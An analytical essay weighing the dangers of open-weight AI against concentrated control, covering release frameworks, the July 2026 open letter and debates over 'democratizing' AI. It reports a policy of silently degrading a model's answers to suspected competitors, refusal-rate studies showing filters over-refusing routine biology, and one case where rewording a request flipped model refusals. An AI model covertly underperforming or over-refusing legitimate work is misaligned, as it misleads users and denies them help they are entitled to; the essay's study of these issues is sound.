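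His argument is weaker for biology because, as he admits, AI might go from doubling the effectiveness of attacks to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone attempts one.

The seriousness of this objection depends on the length of the interval. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes six months, the interval is 4.5 years, and if each takes two months, it is 18 months. Based on Tin and colleagues' data, there are at most about 0.6 fatal biological attacks a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one is 94% in the longer interval and 60% in the shorter one. But an attack would be a useful warning only if it involved AI and investigators found that out. If that happened in one fatal attack in four, the chances of a useful warning would fall to about 50% and 21%.

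Alexander expects more frequent attacks, which would improve these odds. He also counts on hacking to raise the alarm, but a government worried about stolen data might improve computer security and do nothing about biological threats.

The danger may not grow smoothly from two deaths to two thousand. Alexander himself points out that anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin don't scale well. A catastrophe would probably require a contagious disease, and these have a threshold. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person produces about ten cases and dies out. If the figure is 1.1 and the outbreak takes hold, it could eventually infect about 18% of the population unless people change their behaviour or someone intervenes. A small change in the pathogen could therefore turn a failed attack into a disaster, with no moderately bad attack in between.

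A warning is also useful only if governments react well. Buterin cites Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory distancing and vaccination led to a political backlash that he thinks may last for decades. A frightened government might similarly ban the wrong thing, or use up the public's patience before a worse attack.

Alexander's change of mind about OpenAI gives some reason to think a late ban could still work. People who have downloaded a model can't easily train a far better one, so if new releases stopped after a small attack, attackers would mostly be limited to the models already out, though better software built around those models would still help them somewhat. The ban would also have to cover developers in other countries, including China, where the best open-weight models come from.

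Much of Alexander's case is political. He thinks the supporters of open weights are too strong and too convinced to defeat in advance, so a campaign for an early ban would use up its backers' influence and fail. If he is right, little is lost by waiting, even if an early ban would have been safer. He would still support otherwise good policies that happened to restrict open weights, as long as their backers admitted this drawback. He also thinks the benefits of open weights are large enough that their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong, although he would be shocked if they did.

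## What are the dangers of keeping powerful AI in few hands?

A ban on open-weight models, whenever it was imposed, would leave the most capable AI with the companies that build it and the governments that can give them orders. These companies and governments could also misuse it, with far more resources than a terrorist has. The attacks and plots that Tin and colleagues counted killed 980 people in 31 years, whereas twentieth-century governments killed tens of millions of their own citizens.

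Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, partly shares this concern. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He writes that they control large data centres and the best models, and that some could use their products to "brainwash" millions of users. Fortune (2026) reports that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few people have gained, "almost by accident".

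In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei said his main fear is that an authoritarian government will use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or to repress its people. He ranked attacks by criminals and terrorists second. This ranking suits Anthropic, which wants to keep advanced chips away from its Chinese competitors. But he is right that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services, and rules about open weights would not affect such a model.

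### Howard's case against restriction

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a data scientist who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, made one of the fullest arguments against restricting access. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models.

Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. He argues that a regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a controlled service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else grows. He thinks differences in power this large have historically led to violence and the subservience of whole societies.

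The people most frightened of AI have the most reason to worry about who would control it, which is a problem for supporters of licensing. Licensing is unnecessary but tolerable if AI turns out to be only moderately powerful, but if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing gives it to a few companies.

Howard compares the choice of whether to restrict AI to the one societies faced in the Enlightenment. Most earlier societies had kept education and power for an elite because they thought this was safer. Then some trusted ordinary people with schooling, the vote and technology, and prospered. He fears that restricting AI would undo this progress, a reversal he calls the "Dislightenment".

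The comparison with voting works for many uses of AI but not for mass harm. Millions of other voters can outvote a malicious one, but one person could release a plague even if everyone else opposed it.

Howard also argues that restriction would fail, because thieves can copy weights and any large company could afford the roughly $100 million that training then cost. This is in tension with his fear of monopoly. He answers that criminals, governments and big companies would all get full models, while law-abiding people would not. Since then, the cost of training a leading model has risen into the billions, according to Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks. Fewer organizations can now build their own, so the monopoly Howard fears is more likely, and models are less likely to spread as widely as he predicted under restriction.

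### Laboratories as governors

Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) makes a more moderate case. He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, and he rejects the view that AI should be open regardless of the risks. But he objects to private laboratories deciding who may work on the most advanced AI and what research those people may do.

Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI. Researchers complained and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". He writes that a laboratory in this position can begin to see itself as the "governor" of a technology that it merely builds.

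A company could use the same method to mislead a bioterrorist or to hold back a competitor, and the user could not tell which it was doing. But the episode also shows that outsiders can restrain a laboratory. Anthropic has customers, critics and rivals, and it gave way. A security agency running a secret model might have no such outsiders to restrain it.

### Could AI help someone seize power?

People who try to seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refuse. AI that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle unless it refused too.

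In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) describe most earlier work on people using AI to gain power as theoretical. They tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help with shifting power. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of requests to weaken someone else, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when an individual would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would.

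Even when a society stood to lose, the models gave some help more than half the time. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the requests named no illegal methods, some concerned fiction or academic life, and a reply with caveats counted as help. The larger problem is that refusals restrain only ordinary users. A government or company that holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

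Keeping a powerful model in one company's hands also gives the government a single company to pressure, and that company might not be free to refuse. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a dispute between Anthropic and the American government showed how much leverage governments have over AI companies, for example through permits for the power plants that data centres need. He thinks that once mass surveillance is technically possible, little prevents it except a shared expectation that the government won't do it.

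### The price of the panopticon

Fear of mass harm can become a reason to concentrate power, as it does in Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", where AI monitors everyone through tags they wear. People could remove the tag only in places with enough other sensors. Software would blur intimate body parts, and both AI and humans would oversee the monitoring officers.

At Bostrom's price of about $140 per person per year, the system would cost roughly $1.15 trillion a year for today's population. He thinks it could save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

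The harm to people would be harder to measure. Bostrom imagines that after attackers had destroyed a few cities, a government might imprison anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of destroying another. If each prisoner had exactly a 1% chance, 99 out of 100 would be innocent. He expects the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, 8,000 plotters, or roughly one in a million people, would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

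Bostrom lists some reasons against more surveillance. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, majorities could persecute people with unpopular beliefs, and a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He doesn't weigh these dangers against the benefits, saying that the dangers of surveillance are already well known and that he only wants to work out what would follow if the vulnerable world hypothesis were true. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for more surveillance, which is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is.

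The paper describes the harm the cameras might do, but it leaves open the most important question, which is how likely they are to lead to tyranny. That is a reasonable limit for a philosophy paper.

Bostrom admits that even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and showing each of them only the information they need. He also argues that building such a system carefully in calm times might prevent people from building a worse one in a panic. That could be true, though people could make the same argument for almost any emergency power.

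He adds that surveillance to stop lone attackers could also make wars between states more destructive, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. This danger gets less attention.

Governments already have some of the components of AI-enabled authoritarianism. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Torr, Morse and Trager, 2025) lists citywide face recognition, automatic removal of social media posts, and "pre-crime" dashboards that predict offences.

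In a comment posted on the PhilSci Archive, Ćirković argues that the risk of totalitarianism should be weighed alongside the risk of attack. He suspects that oppression creates would-be destroyers, so he fears a vicious circle in which governments respond to them with still more surveillance. He grants, though, that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might be necessary.

Bostrom counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would presumably qualify, so the case for weighing both risks together doesn't depend on this circle.

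### Comparing the two dangers

| | Wide access | Concentrated control |
|---|---|---|
| **Actors** | Perhaps thousands of would-be attackers, mostly incompetent | A few companies and governments, mostly competent |
| **Harm** | Usually small, but at worst a plague that kills billions | Anything from unfair treatment of customers to mass killing by a state |
| **Reversibility** | Nobody can recall the weights or revive the dead, but free institutions may survive | Voters, courts or rebels can sometimes remove a ruler, but AI could make this much harder |
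| **Who can resist** | Almost everyone, including the police and the army | Rivals, employees, judges and voters, if the ruler doesn't control them |

The two dangers also change in different ways as more people or organizations hold the technology. As before, the expected number of successful attempts in a year is Nps, where N is now the number of holders, p is the chance that each one tries, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

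One person's access to a model does little to stop another person's virus, so giving five times as many people access means about five times the risk of a plague.

Other holders of powerful AI can resist an attempt to seize power, which makes it less likely to succeed. Suppose a sole holder has a 1% chance of trying each year and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries, for a yearly risk of 0.5%. With five holders, each as likely to try, the yearly chance of an attempt rises to about 5%. If each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, the total risk falls to about 0.25%. More holders make a takeover less likely only if the chance of success falls by a larger factor than the number of holders rises.

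Musk and Altman's original argument for OpenAI therefore applies better to coups than to plagues. A modest number of strong rivals might provide most of the protection against a coup, and giving a chatbot to a millionth user would add very little.

Neither concentrated nor wide access to AI automatically leads to mass harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a warning about concentrated power has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Warnings about wide access must likewise explain in detail how an attacker would succeed.

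### Do open weights check concentrated power?

David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, says that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the best AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). In the post on X that set off this exchange, Amodei had argued that open models only partly address the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to train and run them.

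The July industry letter, in the copy published by Microsoft (2026), describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can "run on their own infrastructure". For the strongest models, few people have the infrastructure. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, the weights would fill 1,400 gigabytes:

$$2.8\times10^{12}\times0.5\text{ bytes}=1.4\times10^{12}\text{ bytes}$$

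That would take about 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, the most a gaming card had in 2025, plus extra memory to run the model.

Most users of an open-weight model would have to rent the hardware to run it, but they would still have some protection, because if one host raised its prices or banned them, they could run the same model with another. Access to a closed model depends on its developer, and sometimes on the developer's government. Kahn reports that Britain began studying what it would lose without American models after Washington temporarily limited foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model already running on British computers.

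But the hardware has its own monopolies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

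| Part of the industry | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

Open weights add competition among models, which is already the most competitive part of the industry. They do nothing about the single company that makes the chip-printing machines. They may even strengthen the dominant chip designer, since Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when many customers run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. However, Akimitsu's figure for models measures usage, not capability, so two or three companies could have a dangerous lead in capability even if a dozen shared the everyday business.

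Open weights also give everyone access to the same model without letting everyone run the same number of copies. A government that could run a million copies would have 10,000 times as much AI labour as a newspaper that could run a hundred. This matters a great deal for surveillance, which involves watching huge numbers of people at once. The newspaper could use its copies to investigate the government, but it wouldn't have the cameras or the police. A repressive state with no AI laboratory could also download the model, and no developer could see what it was doing or cut it off.

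Open weights are therefore a useful check on the companies that sell AI, but a weak check on governments. They mainly protect customers from high prices, arbitrary refusals and sudden loss of access.

### Limiting both dangers

Konwinski's alternative is a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would share enough computing power for independent scientists to work on advanced AI. He admits that it couldn't match the budgets of the largest laboratories. He also doesn't say whether the commons would publish the weights of its strongest models. If it did, it would spread their dangers as widely as any other open release.

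If the commons kept dangerous models private, it could add independent experts without giving everyone access. Suppose that 30 institutions each let 1,000 people use a dangerous model. If one in a million of those people attempted mass harm each year and half the attempts succeeded, the yearly risk would be about 1.5%, compared with 4.9% if 100,000 experts had access. A 1.5% yearly risk is still serious, so each institution would need to watch its own staff as well as its rivals.

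*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes competition between public, private and open-source AI, oversight bodies that can demand evidence, and expiry dates on any authority given to AI systems. Publicly owned AI would reduce dependence on companies, but it could increase the government's power over citizens. The oversight bodies would have to be independent of both companies and the government.

Ordinary users need some protection from the companies that control AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that concentrated power is worst when people can't understand a decision, negotiate, have the decision reviewed or change providers. If a hosted model refused to help a biologist, for instance, the biologist could be allowed to appeal to a reviewer outside the company. An attacker could appeal too, but would have to explain the project to a reviewer who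 might report it to the police.

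## Where do advocates of open AI draw the line?

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies led by NVIDIA and Microsoft published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in response. Hundreds of companies have since signed it, so it is a good place to look for a limit that supporters of open AI agree on.

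### The letter of July 2026

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but write that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They name no capability that should stay closed. They discuss hackers but never mention biological weapons, where the case for wide access is weakest. They come closest to a limit when they favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The natural reading is harm that has already happened, though a laboratory test might count as a demonstration.

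The signatories do ask for targeted rules on one subject, distillation, which has little to do with mass harm. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. They defend it as ordinary practice but accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models. The most specific rule they propose would therefore protect closed developers' property.

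They also compare open weights to open-source software, which programmers make safer by reading the code and reporting its flaws. In Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, Wang Zhiyuan objects that nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads code. Outsiders can only test the model. Testing is still quite useful, but testers find only the dangers they think to test for.

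News reports disagree about who signed because the list kept growing. NVIDIA's launch-day copy has 25 names, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported at the time. A day later Xinhua counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. PPC Land counted 77 around 27 July. By 3 August there were more than 270 on Microsoft's copy, which lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. It also lacks Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the Chinese developers whose models had prompted much of the argument.

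The letter commits its signatories to little. Two days before the launch, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI could still sign the letter because opposing a ban doesn't commit a company to publishing any particular model. TechRadar called the letter "vague and general enough" to allow several readings.

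### Meta's rules for releasing a model

Some companies have set clearer limits for themselves. Meta is the most interesting example because it championed open weights for years. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, explains how it makes that choice.

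Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards. In biology and chemistry, one such outcome is that people with low or moderate skill become able to use known weapons of medium impact. Another is that a group of experts develops a new biological weapon with high impact. In hacking, Meta worries about AI that finds and exploits flaws in popular software that human experts would need at least a month to find. It tests whether a model could help bring about these outcomes, usually before adding safeguards, and puts the model in one of three classes:

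- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. Meta may release it.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta may release it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** even developing the model further could substantially contribute, or releasing it would make a scenario possible and no safeguard would be enough. Meta restricts access to the weights, and continues development only if it judges the catastrophic risks acceptable.

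These rules apply to both hosted and open-weight models, but a model rated High is harder to make acceptable for open release because classifiers and monitoring protect only a hosted service. Meta therefore promises to update its public risk report if it openly releases a model it had offered only as a closed service.

Meta's choice of baseline also matters. It counts an outcome as "net new" only if people could not achieve it, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. Suppose a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task, out of 10,000, is 10 without AI, 20 with the best existing open-weight model, and 22 with a new one. The new model's marginal risk looks small because it raises the chance by only a tenth over the existing model, but the novice is still more than twice as likely to succeed as with no AI.

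Comparing each model with a world without AI helps avoid the "boiling frog" problem. But Meta's definitions of the three classes don't quantify "substantially", so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same doubling qualifies. Meta also leaves out some harm that builds up gradually or that people can partly repair, and handles it under other rules.

### Has anyone withheld weights because of danger?

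Meta drew a line with Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. The model was Meta's first without open weights, according to The Decoder. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that several risks, above all biological risk, had looked elevated early in the model's training. His remarks appear in telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, which reports that Meta didn't think it could safely contain those risks in an open release.

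This is the clearest case of a developer that normally publishes weights withholding some because of danger. But Meta also had a commercial reason to keep Muse Spark closed. It had spent enormous sums on hardware and researchers, and publishing the weights would have given competitors the model for free.

In August Meta said it was publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would publish those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). If Meta follows its own rules, it should be able to explain why this version of Muse Spark is safer to publish than the original. The version may lack the dangerous abilities, its safeguards may be hard to remove, or later tests may have been more reassuring than the early ones.

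OpenAI set a similar condition for gpt-oss, releasing it only after the company's advisers agreed that even the altered version fell short of High. ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that OpenAI already treated as High in biology, would presumably have failed that test. But OpenAI makes money by selling access to its best models and would probably have kept ChatGPT Agent closed anyway, so it is hard to know whether the condition has ever stopped a release.

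Amodei set out a third version in his July statement for Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He wants the law to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend). He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

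Yet Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic had not released any open-weight model. A small, weak model would pass any reasonable safety test, so danger can't be the only reason Anthropic keeps all its models closed.

Other developers have made their limits less clear. The French company Mistral and Hugging Face both signed the July letter on its first day, which shows that they oppose a ban but not what they would withhold. Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which readily helped CAISI's testers build exploits. Either Z.ai sets its limit above that level of hacking ability, or it has no limit, or it didn't test for the danger. The developers of some specialized biology models, such as Evo 2, restricted the training data instead of withholding the weights.

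### Four positions

Most of these views fall into one of four groups, though some people hold different views about different dangers.

| Position | When should a developer withhold weights? | Who comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on capability | Never because of what the model can do | The July letter, which states no limit |
| Punish harmful use only | Never, because the law should deal with people who do harm | Howard |
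| A limit at measured catastrophic uplift | When tests show that the model would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe | Meta's framework, OpenAI on gpt-oss, Anthropic |
| A limit that moves with defences | Until defenders have had time to prepare | Zuckerberg on hacking |

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg gives the fullest recent argument for **no limit on capability**, though he makes exceptions. He thinks safety comes from a balance of power. He argues that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, and concludes that the long-term answer "isn't to withhold capabilities".

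The comparison works best where both sides have an equal chance to respond. A court hears both lawyers before it rules, but an attacker can release a virus without waiting for the victims' AI to respond. Zuckerberg's better argument is that governments will have far more computing power than criminals, so they can get more out of the same models. This should help the police find a plot or a software flaw, but it helps much less once an epidemic has begun.

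Zuckerberg says developers should keep working to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models, but points out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem. He suspects this is because it is less profitable than hacking. He would rather control physical materials and speed up approval of new treatments than restrict knowledge, but would change his strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge".

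That is hard to reconcile with Meta's own framework, which requires the company to act on test results before anyone is hurt. The framework is the safer guide because the first case of biological harm might be an epidemic.

One position is to **punish only harmful use**, and Howard's comparison of AI to a pen or a computer points towards it. The police arrest the forger, and nobody expects the maker of the pen to prevent forgery. Under this approach, millions of honest users keep their tools, and developers don't have to guess what each user intends. It works well against most fraud but badly against someone who expects to die in the attack, and a conviction after a plague would come too late for the victims.

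Punishment also requires the police to know who was responsible. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. In the same essay, he promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what users do with their AI agents. Both ideas are reasonable, but Meta couldn't report misuse that happened in the private mode. The developer of an open-weight model has the same problem whenever someone runs the model on a private computer.

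**A limit at measured uplift.** This view is attractive because it lets people settle disagreements with evidence. Amodei writes that the extra risk of open models, if any, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Developers could publish a harmless model without further argument, but would have to keep a dangerous one closed unless they found safeguards that would still work after release. However, the tests are imprecise, as the Active Site trial showed.

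A limit also binds only the developers who accept it. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks the Party might, because an engineered plague would threaten China too.

The Next Web uses one of Anthropic's own arguments against it. In June the American government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company complained that the capability that prompted the order was widely available from others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Supporters of open weights make a similar argument against restricting them, that a rule takes the capability only from people who obey it. Amodei can reasonably answer that he wants tests for every capable model, whereas the June order singled out two. But that would require rival governments to agree, and they haven't yet.

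For Zuckerberg, the limit shifts as defences improve, because a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have fixed them. He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training and lend it engineers to help protect critical systems. The government would then fix many of the flaws that the finished model could find before the public got it.

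He opposes a fixed waiting period. If American developers led foreign ones by more than a few months, he thinks taking longer to reduce new risks might be worthwhile. If they were barely ahead, he fears that even a month's delay could lose them the lead. The time available for safety would then depend on both how long defenders needed and how fast competitors were moving.

A few months of preparation could improve defences against software attacks a lot, but defences against biological attacks much less. Amodei expects defence against a pandemic-level virus to take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid vaccines. The developer also can't reverse an open release if defences turn out weaker than expected.

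### Who decides, and who checks?

Meta's April framework lets either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk approve a release. The director works under the chief AI officer, so the same part of the company builds the models and judges whether they are safe. Meta promises to publish a report on each major release, including its test results, though it can remove trade secrets. Employees can report breaches of the rules anonymously.

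In his August essay, Zuckerberg announced a stronger check. Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker" on superintelligence. The board's review should make it harder for one executive to release a dangerous model, but Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta remains founder-controlled. Directors who owe him their seats may find it hard to overrule him.

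OpenAI likewise relied on its own safety advisers for the final judgment on gpt-oss, although outside specialists helped with the tests. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can repeat its tests, which is an advantage over hosted models. But outsiders who find a serious mistake by then can only warn people about it. Mandatory tests of the kind Amodei wants would let them object before the developer releases the weights.

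### Who would profit?

Many of the letter's supporters would make money from open weights. NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, and Shepard (2026) notes that wider adoption would increase its sales. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, including to customers who run open-weight models. According to Huxiu, many American start-ups depend on cheap models and would struggle if they had to buy everything from closed developers. Three of the signatories represent the same set of interests: Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, investment firms that back such start-ups, and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that the two firms helped to found in 2025.

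Meta would also gain from several policies Zuckerberg recommends. He wants fewer American restrictions on training data, legal protection for distillation and no routine delays to new models. He writes that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable".

Closed developers would profit from restrictions on open-weight models, because those models compete with the services they sell. 杨 writes in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when the letter appeared, so they had a particular interest in looking hard to replace. Masnick accuses Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban while supporting measures that would take away what makes open models good.

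Amodei denies that he wants protection from competition. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, though a ban would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. He argues that terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would do nothing about misuse. But he also wants tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and both would slow some of the same competitors.

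OpenAI's decision to sign seems harder to explain by financial interest, because the company sells the most powerful models and the letter encourages customers to save those for the hardest problems and use cheaper ones for everything else. Masnick says OpenAI and Google signed because coverage had come to focus on their absence. If so, OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive.

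## Can one principle separate benign tools from dangerous capabilities?

Supporters of open AI say that giving everyone access to it democratizes it. Critics call this inconsistent, because hardly anyone would praise a company for democratizing uranium or pathogens. The word "democratizing" seems to assume that the thing being shared is benign, and whether that is true of AI is the point in dispute.

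In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues illustrate the charge with the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s science kit that let children measure the radioactivity of uranium. They are grateful for the rules that prevent such a "democratization of uranium" today, though nobody could have made a bomb with the kit. They add that 3-D printers have democratized guns. So people do use "democratize" for dangerous things, but not as praise.

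The charge doesn't show that open access to AI is dangerous. Someone can consistently support public libraries and want anthrax kept locked up. But supporters of open access then need a principle that explains why AI should be treated like library books rather than anthrax, and calling open access "democratization" doesn't provide one.

### Sharing the tool or sharing the decision

Seger and colleagues reply that the word "democratization" gets its moral force from democratic government, not from access. They distinguish the democratization of use, development, profits and governance, and they put governance first because spreading the other three is good only if it suits the people affected. If those people prefer a limit, the limit is the democratic choice. Democracies already restrict some medicines, regulate hazardous laboratories and sign treaties on nuclear weapons. Seger and colleagues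 suggest the term "broad accessibility" for people who only mean that everyone can have something.

The different kinds of democratization can therefore conflict. Fewer people can build on a model if the public votes to license it, while a company that publishes the weights without asking anyone lets more people build on the model but gives nobody else a say in the decision. Seger counts such a release as a setback for democratic governance if it goes against the interests and values of the people it is likely to affect. When Emad Mostaque ran the image-generation company Stability AI, he defended its decision to publish its model by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology in the world, though the public had not voted on Stability AI's decision either.

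Researchers are no more careful with the word "democratization". *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that they mostly use it to mean access and have no shared idea of what democracy is. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that one can meaningfully democratize an AI company's board, but not the tools the company provides.

Acosta-Navas and colleagues value democracy as a fair, free and equal way of making collective decisions. They also think democratic governance is particularly good at avoiding very bad outcomes, though they offer no evidence for that in the essay. They and Seger say who should decide, but voters would still need to know what makes a model dangerous. A published model also spreads across borders, so a vote in one country can expose people elsewhere to harm without giving them a say.

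### Four cases

Four AI systems serve as examples here: a general chatbot of ordinary ability, a model that finds flaws in software, a model that helps people work out why a virology experiment failed, and a model that designs proteins.

On the evidence so far, a sensible policy would leave the chatbot open to everyone and let defenders use the flaw finder before the public gets it. It would restrict the most dangerous virology help, and leave most protein-design models open but hold back a few. Someone more or less worried about risk would adjust these judgments, but we can use them to check each criterion.

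| | General chatbot | Flaw finder | Virology troubleshooter | Protein-design model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensible policy** | Open | Defenders first | Restrict the most dangerous help | Open, with a few exceptions |
| Maker's purpose | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Subject area | Open | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Worst harm possible | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Added uplift | Open | Restrict | Restrict if tests confirm it | Open for novices, unclear for experts |
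| Offence-defence balance | No single answer | Defenders first | Restrict | No single answer |
| Reversibility of harm | Open | Open | Restrict | Restrict if the product could spread |

### The maker's purpose and the subject area

Judging systems by their makers' purpose would leave all four open, because nearly everyone who builds them means well. RAND notes that developers intend biological AI tools for good ends such as treating disease, but that people could misuse some of them. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how two researchers in 2021 made a drug-discovery system look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

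Purpose is a better guide to the capabilities of a narrow model. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, point out that developers usually know what such a model will be able to do before training starts. The developers of EVEScape, for example, set out to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system. Those predictions are useful both for designing a vaccine and for defeating one. A good purpose therefore doesn't show that a tool is safe, although a bad purpose can be reason enough to reject one, such as an app made for faking nude pictures of real people.

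The user's purpose is no better a test, because users can lie about it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe two requests for identical actions on a computer system that differed only in how the user introduced them. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

A rule based on subject area would be easy to write, but it would probably restrict everything to do with viruses, proteins or hacking, including many tools that there is little reason to restrict. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that an earlier assessment rated 13 of 57 leading biological tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. A ban on the subject would also restrict the other 29, about half of the total.

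Filters that react to a task's subject can also miss the danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models, in 16 configurations, on two kinds of biology task. The 61 routine tasks came from published research but often contained alarming words, as did one resembling work on antivenom. The other 46 were fictional and sounded ordinary, but had a hazard hidden in the attached data. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks at a higher rate than hazardous ones.

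Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model could reason about the task. Configurations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the wording triggered both. The test was designed to be hard on filters, so it doesn't show how often they fail in everyday use, but it shows that a filter can be very strict about biology without being good at spotting dangerous biology.

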